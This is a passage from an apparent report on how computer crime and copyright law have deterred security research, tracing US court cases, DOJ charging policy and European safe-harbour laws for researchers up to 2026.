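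The two companies sued Lynn and the Black Hat conference. Lynn settled within 24 hours and accepted a permanent injunction. According to eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw*, he had to hand over everything he had on the flaw and stop reverse engineering Cisco's code. Black Hat's founder spent more than three months dealing with lawyers before the companies dropped their claim against the conference.

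Cisco's position had some merit. The company had been shipping corrected software since April, and its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) says it objected to how Lynn disclosed the flaw, not to his finding it. Cisco's legal argument concerned trade secrets and reverse engineering, so a narrower hacking law would not have helped Lynn.

The CFAA was central to a suit that the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) brought in 2008 against three MIT undergraduates. They planned to explain weaknesses in Boston's subway fare cards at the DEFCON conference on 10 August and had advertised "free subway rides for life". According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), the students met the MBTA on 5 August, toned down the advertisement and agreed to write a summary of the flaws, but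 refused to hand over their presentation. The MBTA sued three days later. On Saturday 9 August, the judge on duty forbade the students to give out information that would help anyone get round the fare system. He reasoned that the talk would be the "transmission" of a program and that the harm to fare collection would be "damage" under the Act.

Another judge lifted the order on 19 August, but by then the conference was over and the authority had put the students' slides in a public court filing. The judge thought that the Act probably covered technical transmissions and not a talk, and he doubted that the authority had shown the required $5,000 loss.

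The weekend judge's reading was close to the theory the Justice Department had abandoned in McDanel's case five years earlier. The department's concession protected McDanel, but it did not bind a transit authority or a judge in Boston.

### An arrest under contract

Unlike McDanel and Cuthbert, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn had a client who had asked for the test. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire, to try to break into its computers and buildings. On 11 September 2019 police found the two men in the Dallas County courthouse. Six officers from two agencies confirmed the assignment and told the men they were free to go, according to the men's lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and, within a minute of meeting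 the men, decided to jail them.

The original charges were burglary and possessing burglary tools, according to Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020). Only trespass was left by 30 January 2020, when the county attorney dropped the case (Coalfire, 2020). The two men sued, and on 21 January 2026 Dallas County and Leonard agreed to pay them $600,000. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the settlement confirms that the men's work was authorised. A settlement doesn't decide that, though a county confident of winning would probably not have paid so much.

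The case involved burglary law, but the same problem would arise under computer crime law if the target were a server. The state's court administration had permitted the men to enter a building that the county's sheriff thought was his to protect. Diaz calls it a "turf war" and complains that the Judicial Branch tried to distance itself from the men after the arrest. A contract that may be a good defence in court is less useful for avoiding arrest when the officer doubts that the client had the right to sign it.

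### What researchers said they gave up

These cases became famous because they were unusual, so they cannot show how many other people changed their behaviour. In 2015 the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, brought together companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to discuss vulnerability disclosure. One of their working groups made an early attempt to find out by surveying 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that 60% chose the possibility of a legal threat as a reason for hesitating to report a flaw.

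Other answers in the survey suggest that the law deterred researchers less than that figure, which campaigners often cite, implies. Some 92% normally used coordinated disclosure, which means working with the maker or an intermediary before going public. Only about 17 people, or 4%, normally told nobody. The group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might lead people to report in a way they would not otherwise choose. Researchers who went public early usually did so because the company had stopped communicating.

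The group had recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected most of them to have experience with disclosure. Someone who had stopped looking for flaws in 2010 would have had little reason to answer. The question also covered any threat of legal action, including a letter, so not everyone in the 60% feared prosecution.

In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues asked more directly about abandoned work. They wrote to 1,369 people who had posted on security mailing lists and received 110 usable replies (8%).

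| What respondents reported | Share of the 110 |
| --- | --- |
| Had feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target | 38% |
| Had dropped or changed a project because of that fear | About 26% |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
| Had been a defendant in court | Just under 2% |

To avoid leading respondents, they asked about legal concerns alongside four other reasons for passing over a target: an unpopular product, too little data, too little computing power, or too much time needed. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to strongly agree that legal concerns were a reason as they were for the others, but also slightly more likely to strongly disagree. The law therefore seems to have mattered a great deal to some researchers and not at all to others, and the paper states that it did not drive most researchers'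 decisions. Some of those affected had already finished the work. One wrote of having "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another had destroyed the notes.

The same team tested the obvious advice to ask first. Two academics and two independent researchers asked 75 companies for permission to examine a product. Excluding companies that might not have received the request and exchanges that the team itself ended, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independents from 2 of 20. Four companies wanted editorial control over what the researchers published. Several companies asked for telephone calls, which the team refused, so a researcher willing to take calls might have done better. Even so, the large gap between academics and independents supports the complaint that a legal exception requiring the owner's consent is of little use to outsiders. The team also had trouble recruiting,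 as two researchers who had been willing to send requests withdrew because they feared retaliation from companies.

Interviews give a better idea of how researchers weigh these risks. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, interviewed 20 researchers, half of them academics. They found participants by asking early interviewees to suggest others. According to a summary quoted in Schneier's *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (2018), technical limits, ethics and law all shaped the researchers' choices, and the CFAA stood out among the legal concerns. In an earlier white paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2017) warned that if researchers wrote down any ethical limits they agreed on, such as not experimenting on a live system when this could affect bystanders, lawmakers could turn those limits into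 legal rules with unintended consequences.

In the newest and most detailed study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. Some researchers had abandoned projects or withheld findings, while others had carried on regardless. In a summary of the work, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) describe "stockpiling", in which people keep the flaws they find because they are afraid to report them. One researcher refused a stranger's offer of a large sum for such a collection and for silence, but admitted to having thought about it.

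Park and Thomas's interviews are good evidence of how fear leads people to keep flaws secret, but not of how often it happens. Park and Thomas chose people because they had experience of legal risk, and they warn that their data do not allow quantitative comparisons. Disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection for researchers, wrote in *Above the Parapets* (2026) that this stockpiling is happening "at scale", which the interviews cannot support.

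None of the four studies compares research before and after a change in the law, so none can show how much more work researchers would have done under a narrower statute. All of them rely on people's own accounts of their motives. People with a grievance are more willing to answer, which probably inflates the reported effect, while people who left the field are hard to find, which probably reduces it. The figures support only a rough estimate, but a substantial minority of working researchers appear to have given up some work because of the law.

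### Whether rare prosecutions matter

In comments to the US Copyright Office, which Gamero-Garrido and colleagues quote, the software trade group BSA objected that supporters of a research exemption had "put very little in the record" to show that researchers were declining to test. When the Department of Justice announced a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith researchers, it also said that it had never been interested in prosecuting them.

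Federal prosecutors seem to have put very few good-faith researchers on trial. McDanel is the only clear example among these cases. Cuthbert was prosecuted in England, a county sheriff arrested the Coalfire testers, and people still disagree about whether Auernheimer acted in good faith.

The law is supposed to deter some testing, so some of the fear may also have been useful. A person who decides not to probe a hospital's live system without permission may have spared patients a dangerous failure, but the surveys would count that decision the same as a decision to drop a harmless study of a toy.

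But a small risk can deter someone who has little to gain. Suppose a researcher thinks reporting a flaw carries a one in a thousand chance of prosecution, and that a prosecution would cost her $500,000 in legal fees and lost income. Her expected loss is $500. She might accept that for an expected reward of $5,000, but only 15% of the researchers in the NTIA survey expected any payment. The researcher bears the whole risk of a report, though most of the benefit goes to the product's users. She also can't reliably tell whether the chance of prosecution is one in a thousand or one in a million, because the statute is vague and the few cases are unusual.

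Counting prosecutions also misses how companies use criminal law to threaten researchers. In the survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, about twelve times as many people had received a legal threat as had been in court. One respondent said that a manufacturer's lawyers had threatened lawsuits and arrest under the CFAA. British experts foresaw this when Parliament amended the Computer Misuse Act. Malcolm Hutty, quoted in ITPro's *CMA amendments have "chilling effect" on security research*, expected companies to send take-down notices even where prosecutors did not intend to bring a case. A lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often gave up as soon as he or a colleague replied. This suggests that many threats were weak and that they worked best on people who could not afford a lawyer.

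The laws also deterred organisations that had lawyers. New America's Open Technology Institute says in *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* that concern about CFAA and DMCA penalties limited which connected devices it tested for security and privacy and which findings it published.

The better objection to blaming criminal law is that researchers had other things to fear. The researchers Park and Thomas interviewed mentioned contract law far more often than the CFAA, because ordinary research can break a product's terms of service. Lynn's case depended on similar claims. But for most of this period, American courts disagreed about whether breaking terms of service could itself be a federal crime, so researchers who worried about breaking a contract also had reason to worry about prosecution.

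## How American courts and prosecutors narrowed the law, 2015 to 2026

Congress never passed Aaron's Law. The Copyright Office, the federal courts and the Department of Justice made the changes that helped security researchers. None of them could amend the CFAA, so each could remove only part of the legal risk.

### The copyright exemption

The Librarian of Congress grants the DMCA's three-year exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in 2015, two groups of academics asked for an exemption for security research on any software, while other petitions covered vehicles and medical implants. The Federal Register (2015) records that carmakers, John Deere and medical device companies opposed the petitions, partly because criminals could use what researchers found. The Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration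 also had "significant reservations", but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) supported a broad exemption.

The Librarian of Congress granted a narrow exemption covering consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using or would use. The researcher had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm, and break no other law, including the CFAA. Except for voting machines, she also had to wait twelve months before starting, a third of the exemption's term.

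Even so, after hearing both sides, the Register found that digital locks had hindered legitimate research and that the exceptions Congress wrote in 1998 were inadequate. Communications of the ACM observed that the Office had now officially said the rules had a chilling effect. Companies had wanted researchers to be required to warn the manufacturer before publishing, but the Register refused because opinion on disclosure was so divided. She required only that researchers use their findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the devices or their users.

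Edward Felten, whose paper the recording industry had tried to suppress in 2001, helped to widen the exemption in 2018. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, represented him and another computer scientist, Alex Halderman, and its *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* describes the result. The Librarian of Congress removed the list of devices and the word "controlled", which had suggested that research had to take place in a laboratory. The new version also covered other people's computer systems, if the owner or operator authorised the work.

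Until 2021, the DMCA exemption for security research applied only if the researcher broke no other law. Rapid7, a security company, lobbied against this condition. Its *Thawing Out the Chilling Effect Of DMCA Section 1201* (2021) notes that a researcher could have lost her protection by breaching the electrical code or China's rules on disclosing flaws. The Department of Justice supported removing the condition. The new text, in the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021), states instead that the exemption is no defence under other laws. A researcher could still be unsure what "without authorization" meant in the CFAA, but violating that Act would no longer disqualify her from the copyright exemption.

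The exemption is now useful to someone who buys a lock, a car or a router and takes it apart at home. It doesn't protect someone who tests a company's live website without permission. It also covers only digital locks on computer programs, so it might not have protected Felten in 2000, when he was breaking locks on music. Rapid7 adds that it doesn't reduce the legal risk of using security tools, which the DMCA restricts separately. The exemption must also be renewed every three years. In the round announced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), the Librarian refused a separate exemption for research on AI.

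### Fictitious job seekers

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to post fictitious jobs, create fictitious job seekers and compare how the sites ranked them. They would state in every posting and profile that it was fictitious, and pay any fees. But the sites they planned to study, including LinkedIn and Monster, prohibited false information in their terms of service. If breaking those terms made access unauthorised, the study would be a federal crime. In June 2016, they joined two other academics and a journalism organisation in suing the government in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The case became *Sandvig v. Barr*.

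The government argued that the researchers faced no credible threat of prosecution, partly because the Attorney General's guidance cautioned against such charges. The Justice Department issued that guidance in 2014 but did not release it until 2016, and then only because of this lawsuit, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016). The Intercept's publisher was one of the plaintiffs. The head of the Department's computer crime section said he did not expect a prosecution over facts like these, but testified that one was not "impossible".

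That was not enough for Judge John Bates, who wanted a specific promise not to prosecute. He quoted an earlier ruling that the Constitution "does not leave us at the mercy of noblesse oblige". The researchers could therefore bring their case even though no prosecutor had threatened them.

On 27 March 2020 Judge Bates ruled that the researchers' plan was not a crime. In his view, most of the internet is open to everyone, and people need authorisation only for the parts that an owner has made private. Entering those parts is illegal if someone gets past an "authentication gate", such as a password prompt, that checks whether the user has access rights. Bates took this idea from Kerr. Agreeing to terms of service is not such a gate. Terms are long, change often and are read by few people, so they give poor warning of a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law would also risk turning each webmaster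 into "his own legislature".

The decision was a clear but fragile success for people who study how websites treat their users. After deciding that the plan was legal, Bates dismissed the case as moot, so he issued no order against the government and didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects such research. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) noted that courts outside the District of Columbia did not have to follow his decision. Bates also left open whether websites could sue over violations of their terms, and whether a cease-and-desist letter could end a person's right to visit a public site.

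Like Kerr's proposal, the ruling did less for security researchers, who often have to test the barrier itself.

### Van Buren and the gates

The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) arose from an FBI sting, not from research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and complained to the sheriff's office. The FBI then arranged for Albo to offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren did so with his own valid login, although his training had made clear that the database was only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access under the CFAA, and he got 18 months in prison.

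The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's opinion depended largely on the meaning of "so" in the Act's phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean "in those circumstances", which would make the Act cover breaches of any explicit limit from any source, including an employer's policy. On that reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it again to write a job application to a competitor.

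Barrett read "so" as referring to the only method the definition had already mentioned, which is using a computer that one is allowed to access. The question is then whether the employee may open that folder on that computer at all. She called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it, and his reasons don't matter. Van Buren could enter the database, so he had not committed this crime.

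Justice Barrett added that the government's reading would have criminalised a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared computers to land, where someone with permission to enter for one purpose trespasses by entering for another. The comparison suits a police database, whose users learn the rules in training, much better than it suits a website whose terms hardly anyone reads.

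The Van Buren ruling made researchers safer because it bound every court in the country. A person with an ordinary account doesn't exceed her authorised access merely because the company dislikes her purpose. But the test disregards all motives, including a tester's wish to get a flaw fixed as well as Van Buren's wish for $5,000. A tester who opens another customer's file to show that she can has still opened a file that was off limits to her.

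The Court also didn't decide what can count as a gate. In footnote 8 it left open whether the test "turns only on technological (or 'code-based') limitations on access" or also on contracts and policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) sets out three possible readings:

- A written rule might count if it closes an area completely. An employee whose employer forbids her ever to open the games folder would then commit a crime by playing solitaire, whereas one who breaks a rule that computers are for business use would not.
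- The test might be mostly technological, with written rules as context. A password would restrict access less if the company shared it and had a policy of letting people use it.
- A company might be able to close the gate to one person by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

The last reading is the most worrying for researchers, since companies already send such letters to people whose findings they dislike. The Congressional Research Service notes that several passages in the opinion weigh against this reading because they treat the offence as a form of hacking. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, written by someone who uses and teaches these research methods, finds less to worry about after the ruling and expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly. Zhao (2023) wants more certainty and proposes a "double-door" test that would require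 two gates for a violation instead of one.

### The 2022 charging policy

On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice replaced its 2014 guidance. In the old version, it had said only that a prosecution for breaking a website's terms "may not be warranted", and the Supreme Court had cited this weak wording as a sign that such prosecutions were a real danger. The department announced that the new policy, for the first time, directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes this as putting a longstanding informal position into writing.

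Under section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, which contains the Department of Justice's instructions to its own lawyers, a prosecutor "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the accused did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The accused must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid any harm, and must use what she learns primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer.

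Most of this comes from the copyright exemption, but the Department broadened it by adding online services and asking for a safe "manner" of working instead of a safe "environment". It also left out the exemption's separate condition that the researcher have lawfully acquired the device or have the operator's permission. A researcher can therefore qualify even if she tested somebody else's live website without asking, which no other American protection of the period covered.

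The word "solely" is less helpful, because people also look for flaws to earn money, finish a doctorate or, like Michael Lynn, find a job. A sensible prosecutor would not hold these motives against them, but nothing in the text prevents it. The policy's one example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the product's owners. Claiming an advertised reward is clearly different, but it is harder to classify a researcher who writes to a company with no reward scheme, describes a flaw in general terms and asks what the details are worth.

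The definition probably wouldn't cover Andrew Auernheimer's case. His associate collected far more email addresses from AT&T's website than they needed to prove the flaw, so it would be hard to argue that the work was designed to avoid any harm. Auernheimer's better argument today would be that the website had no barrier to access.

#### Knowledge and terms of service

Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the accused knew the facts that made her access unauthorised, though not that she knew the law. They can rely on written warnings, her own statements, or technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed. This requirement protects someone who accidentally enters an unmarked part of a website. It protects a tester much less, because she usually knows about the barrier she is testing, so she has to depend on the good-faith paragraph.

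The Department went further than the Supreme Court on terms of service. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access unless code or configuration divides the computer into separate areas, and breaking a public website's terms is never enough on its own. A narrow exception, similar to the solitaire example, covers written rules that ban a person from particular files in all circumstances. The Department also accepts that a clear cease-and-desist letter ends the recipient's authorisation once she has read and understood it. A company that wants to frighten a researcher can therefore still change her legal position with a letter, although the good-faith paragraph continues to apply.

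#### Consultation with specialists

Before bringing any CFAA charge, a federal prosecutor must consult the Justice Department's specialists in the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section. A prosecutor who wants to bring a charge against the section's written recommendation may have to inform the Deputy Attorney General first, and needs the Deputy Attorney General's approval if the charge is exceeding authorised access. The consultation requirement may be the most valuable part of the policy, because specialists are less likely to mistake a test for an attack. It might have stopped the case against Bret McDanel, whose conviction the government later admitted was an error.

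However, the duty applies only to charges. During an investigation, consulting a specialist in the local district is just "best practice", even when prosecutors are about to use legal process to obtain electronic evidence. Agents could therefore take a researcher's computers before anyone with the right expertise had asked whether she was acting in good faith.

#### What the policy leaves out

The policy has survived a change of administration, and in May 2026 the manual still had the 2022 text except for one cross-reference removed from the part on national security cases. But as with other charging policies, the Department can withdraw it, whereas some European countries have written safe harbours into statute. The policy also creates no enforceable right, so a researcher charged in breach of it could not have the case dismissed on that ground.

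The federal policy does not bind state prosecutors, and one part of it may even send cases to them. Federal prosecutors must consider whether another jurisdiction would prosecute effectively if they declined. This avoids duplicated effort in an ordinary theft case, but a researcher whose federal case is dropped could then face prosecution in state court under a different statute.

Private parties can also still sue, so Boston's transit authority could bring the same suit against the MIT students today. *Van Buren* would help the students more than the charging policy would, because it interprets the statute itself. The majority described recoverable "damage" and "loss" as technological harms, such as corrupted files, which a talk about fare cards does not cause. A company that has paid consultants to investigate a real intrusion would have a stronger claim, even if the intruder was trying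 to help.

### Permission from the company

A researcher depends much less on a prosecutor's restraint if the system's owner has agreed to the test. Many companies now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test and how to report a flaw. A bug bounty is a similar arrangement that pays for useful reports. For example, a shop might invite anyone to attack its website and app, but exclude the payment system, forbid attempts to overload the servers, and promise not to sue anyone who follows these rules.

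Such an invitation authorises access as well as promising leniency. The CFAA forbids access without authorisation, so a person who has the owner's authorisation and stays within it has not committed the access offences. She can make the same argument if she is prosecuted under a state law that also requires a lack of authorisation, or if the company later sues over what it had allowed. The permission also satisfies the copyright exemption's condition for testing systems that belong to someone else.

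The weak point is usually the scope of the company's permission. Suppose the researcher finds that a flaw in the shop's website leads into its payment system. If she stops there, she may be unable to show how serious the flaw is, and the company may dismiss her report. If she continues, she goes beyond what the company permitted. The charging policy would probably still cover her if she took care to avoid harm, but the company's promise not to sue would no longer apply.

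A company can authorise access only to what it controls. Its payment system may belong to a bank, and its app may store data on a cloud provider's machines. The bank has made no promise to the tester and may take them for an intruder. The Coalfire testers had the same problem with the sheriff in Iowa. The federal policy would reduce this risk in a computer case, because it rules out a charge of access without authorisation if anyone with the authority to permit the access did so. It doesn't settle who has that authority when two organisations disagree.

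A researcher may also break one of the company's other conditions. For example, a bounty programme may require her to keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it. If the company does nothing for a year and she publishes, it may argue that she never had valid permission. Federal prosecutors have said they will not argue that a breach of contract automatically cancels earlier authorisation. The company can still make that argument in a civil court, where it can also sue for breach of contract.

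The companies with the best policies also tend to be the ones that researchers had the least reason to fear. New America notes that disclosure norms have changed but that researchers have not always found a receptive audience. In a test by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, independent researchers who asked companies for permission rarely got it. Contractual permission works well for research that a company wants, but it does not protect someone who suspects the company is hiding a flaw unless the company made a public promise before it knew what she would find.

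### Whether researchers felt safer

Most of those who welcomed these changes in print were lawyers and campaigners. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) said that the charging policy gave ethical hackers "some welcome clarity". Rapid7 judged in 2021 that legal protection for independent research was significantly greater than a few years before, though it was describing a reform it had helped to win. Both assessments seem right about the law, but neither measured whether anyone took on a project they would previously have dropped.

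Earlier surveys and interviews about researchers' fears can't fill that gap, because none measured the effect of a change in the law. Insurance Journal (2022) called worries about prosecution "largely theoretical" when it reported the new policy, but noted that critics could point to numerous cases of misuse. If federal prosecutions of careful researchers were already very rare, the policy could not reduce them by much. Its main benefit would then have to come from persuading researchers that they were safe, which required them to know about the policy, trust it and believe that it would last.

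*Van Buren* probably gave researchers more lasting confidence than Justice Department policy did, because a new Attorney General can't withdraw a Supreme Court decision. But it limited the use of terms of service only under the CFAA, so a company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract.

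## Safe harbours for researchers written into law outside the United States, 2013 to 2026

The American charging policy protects researchers only while the Department of Justice keeps it. Belgium and Portugal have changed their criminal law. Germany drafted a similar change but never passed it, and Britain has announced a reform but has not published a defence for researchers. The Netherlands acted before any of them. Like the United States, it relies on prosecutors' restraint, but it gives researchers much more detail about how to behave.

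### The Dutch bargain

In December 2012 the Dutch justice minister, Ivo Opstelten, sent parliament a guideline for companies and for outsiders who find flaws in their systems. Under it, a company publishes rules for testing and promises not to go to the police if a researcher follows them. The minister's letter, *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie, 2012), says the guideline does not change criminal law. Prosecutors can bring a case even if the company doesn't complain.

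The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, later revised the guideline as *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Under the new version, a researcher should go no further than needed to show the flaw and should tell the owner first, confidentially and as soon as possible. She may not make her report conditional on a reward, though the guideline encourages companies to offer one. The two sides agree on when to publish, usually after about 60 days for software and six months for hardware.

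If a researcher has clearly kept to a company's disclosure policy, Dutch police and prosecutors will "in principle" not open a criminal investigation. Many organisations have no policy, but prosecutors don't automatically treat a researcher as a suspect for that reason. They ask whether she acted in a substantial public interest, whether her actions were proportionate, and whether she could have reached her goal less intrusively (Openbaar Ministerie, *What is ethical hacking / Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure?*, 2024).

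These questions come from court decisions, and researchers have often failed them. The prosecutors' own digest, Openbaar Ministerie's *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020), describes three cases. In each, the court accepted that the hacker had served the public interest and still held that his access was unlawful:

- A man overheard a login for a medical website and looked at a number of patients' files. The court thought one or two would have been enough. It also held that he should have given the people responsible time to respond before anyone called a broadcaster.
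- Another man copied a few customers' details by hand, then wrote a script that collected the data of 80,000 people. He could have stopped at the first few.
- A third got into a hospital's system and told a journalist he trusted to warn the hospital before publishing. The court accepted this way of reporting. But he had logged in again afterwards and searched the medical data for a Dutch celebrity.

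The second and third men clearly went too far. The first case is more worrying, because the difference between two files and several is much harder to see while working out how bad a leak is than it is later in court. The prosecution service acknowledges that hackers find these judgments difficult, and tells its staff to take that into account. If an investigation shows that someone kept to the policy, the service also advises closing the case on the ground that he was wrongly treated as a suspect, rather than for lack of evidence.

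The rule about telling the owner first also has a practical problem, because warnings don't always arrive. One Dutch volunteer group scans the internet for flaws and warns the people affected. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure en notificatie in het licht van NIS2* (Horst, Jansen and Scherpenisse, 2025) cites an estimate that in some of the group's 2023 investigations, about 41% of the warnings didn't reach the intended recipient.

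### Belgium's 24 hours

Until 2023, a Belgian researcher who tested a system without permission committed a crime, even with good intentions. A legal safe harbour took effect on 15 February that year, as described in the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *New legal framework for reporting IT vulnerabilities*. The agency called it the first comprehensive national safe harbour in Europe, according to PortSwigger's *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers*. The rules, now articles 22 and 23 of a 2024 cybersecurity act, apply even if the system's owner never invited a test. They cover anyone, including the target's own employees, as DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) points out.

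The protection is a legal justification for listed offences, among them unauthorised access, copying data, possessing hacking tools and intercepting communications. A researcher who meets the conditions therefore has an answer in court as well as a promise from prosecutors. Guidance from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) describes the protection as covering civil law too. It applies only to systems in Belgium, and the conditions are strict:

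- She must have no intent to defraud or harm, and do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw and report it.
- She must send a short notice to both the owner and the CCB within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw, and a full one within 72 hours, with steps to reproduce it.
- She may not try to make money from the flaw unless the owner agreed to a reward beforehand.
- She may not publish details without the CCB's consent.
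- For some bodies, including the police, the courts, the defence ministry and the main nuclear sites, she needs a written agreement before she starts.

The guidance lists malware, phishing, guessing passwords by brute force and overloading a server as examples of methods that may be disproportionate. Under the guidance, the 24 hours begin only when a researcher should reasonably have known, after a reasonable time to investigate, that she had found a potential flaw. That makes the deadline less harsh, but she can't be sure in advance how much time a judge will consider reasonable. The CCB checks whether she met the conditions, but only the judicial authorities can decide whether she did.

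The publication rule has drawn the most criticism. Horst and colleagues quote a researcher, De Vaere, who says that the CCB "seems to rarely grant permission" and that researchers have to stay silent even when nobody fixes the flaw. Horst and colleagues doubt that the added legal certainty is worth the lost openness, since companies fix flaws partly because they expect the public to hear about them. The CCB's guidance, updated in August 2025, partly addresses the complaint by letting researchers assume that the CCB has no objection if it hasn't decided within 90 days of a formal request to publish. But the CCB can still refuse within the 90 days, and the guidance doesn't limit how long a refusal lasts.

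### Portugal and the European directive

Portugal introduced its exemption in a decree-law of 4 December 2025, in force since 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). The decree-law added article 8-A, "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity", to the cybercrime law. The article covers unauthorised access and interception of data. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* notes that the exemption can protect testing without explicit authorisation.

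Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* explains that the researcher must act solely to find flaws she didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them. She must report them immediately to the owner and to the national cybersecurity centre. She may not disrupt a service, alter or delete data, use methods such as phishing and malware, or seek an economic advantage beyond her normal professional pay. She must keep any data she obtains confidential and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

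Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* also lists the condition that the researcher must not violate personal data protected by law. This could exclude a lot of useful work, because the most serious leaks are usually leaks of personal data, and it is hard to confirm one without looking at some. If a court decided that looking at a stranger's record was a violation, the exemption would not cover the cases where the public most needs a warning. Belgium deals with this more sensibly. Its guidance treats the researcher as responsible under European privacy law for the data she handles, and tells her to take as little as possible, keep it secure and delete it afterwards.

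The Portuguese decree-law and the Belgian act of 2024 both implement the NIS2 Directive, the European Union's 2022 law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, but the directive did not oblige either country to protect researchers from prosecution. Article 12 requires each member state to name a national team that receives reports of flaws, anonymously if the reporter asks, and acts as an intermediary between researchers and companies. The directive mentions liability only in its preamble, which encourages governments to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. A country can therefore comply fully by naming a team while leaving the people who report to it open to prosecution. Horst and colleagues found in October 2025 that the Dutch bill to implement the directive likewise let individuals report to the authorities but did not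 deal with how they find flaws or what a system's owner may do to them in response.

### A readable password in Germany

German law punishes a person who gets access to data that is specially secured against unauthorised access. A case that began in 2021 shows that weak security can be enough for the law to apply. A programmer was working for a customer of Modern Solution, whose software connects shops to online marketplaces, when he found an unencrypted password in the program. The password opened a database with information on about 700,000 shoppers. He checked the flaw and helped make it public, and the company reported him to the police.

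The local court at first refused to hold a trial because it didn't think such a password secured anything, but a higher court overruled it. In January 2024 the local court convicted him and fined him €3,000, and two appeals failed. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from the German Informatics Society (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), presents the case as ethical hacking that the courts treated as a crime because the system had a password. The courts' view has some merit, since a weak password is still a security measure and an intruder shouldn't go free because it was easy to get past. But the statute gave the courts no way to consider why he had accessed the system.

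On 4 November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft that would have changed this. Access would not be "unauthorised" if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the Federal Office for Information Security, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw. The draft set no deadline and no rules on payment or publication. Because it was an exemption from the offence, prosecutors would have had to prove that a suspect fell outside it. The governing coalition collapsed two days later and the draft lapsed with it.

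The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in its founding agreement, but in August 2026 Petersen and colleagues were still asking for the law to change. They report that many companies thank people who point out flaws, but that volunteers who fear prosecution prefer to report through the Federal Office or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. Both now receive more reports than they can easily handle, and the club depends on volunteers to process them. The reports still arrive, but the delay gives attackers more time.

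### Britain's promised reform

The judge who convicted Daniel Cuthbert in 2005 regretted having to do so, and a British judge would still have to convict him today. Since 2020 the CyberUp Campaign, a group that includes security companies, has asked for a public interest defence in the Computer Misuse Act. It wants courts to consider the balance of harm and benefit, proportionality, intent and competence. The competence factor could disadvantage self-taught researchers, much as the American exception for encryption research did.

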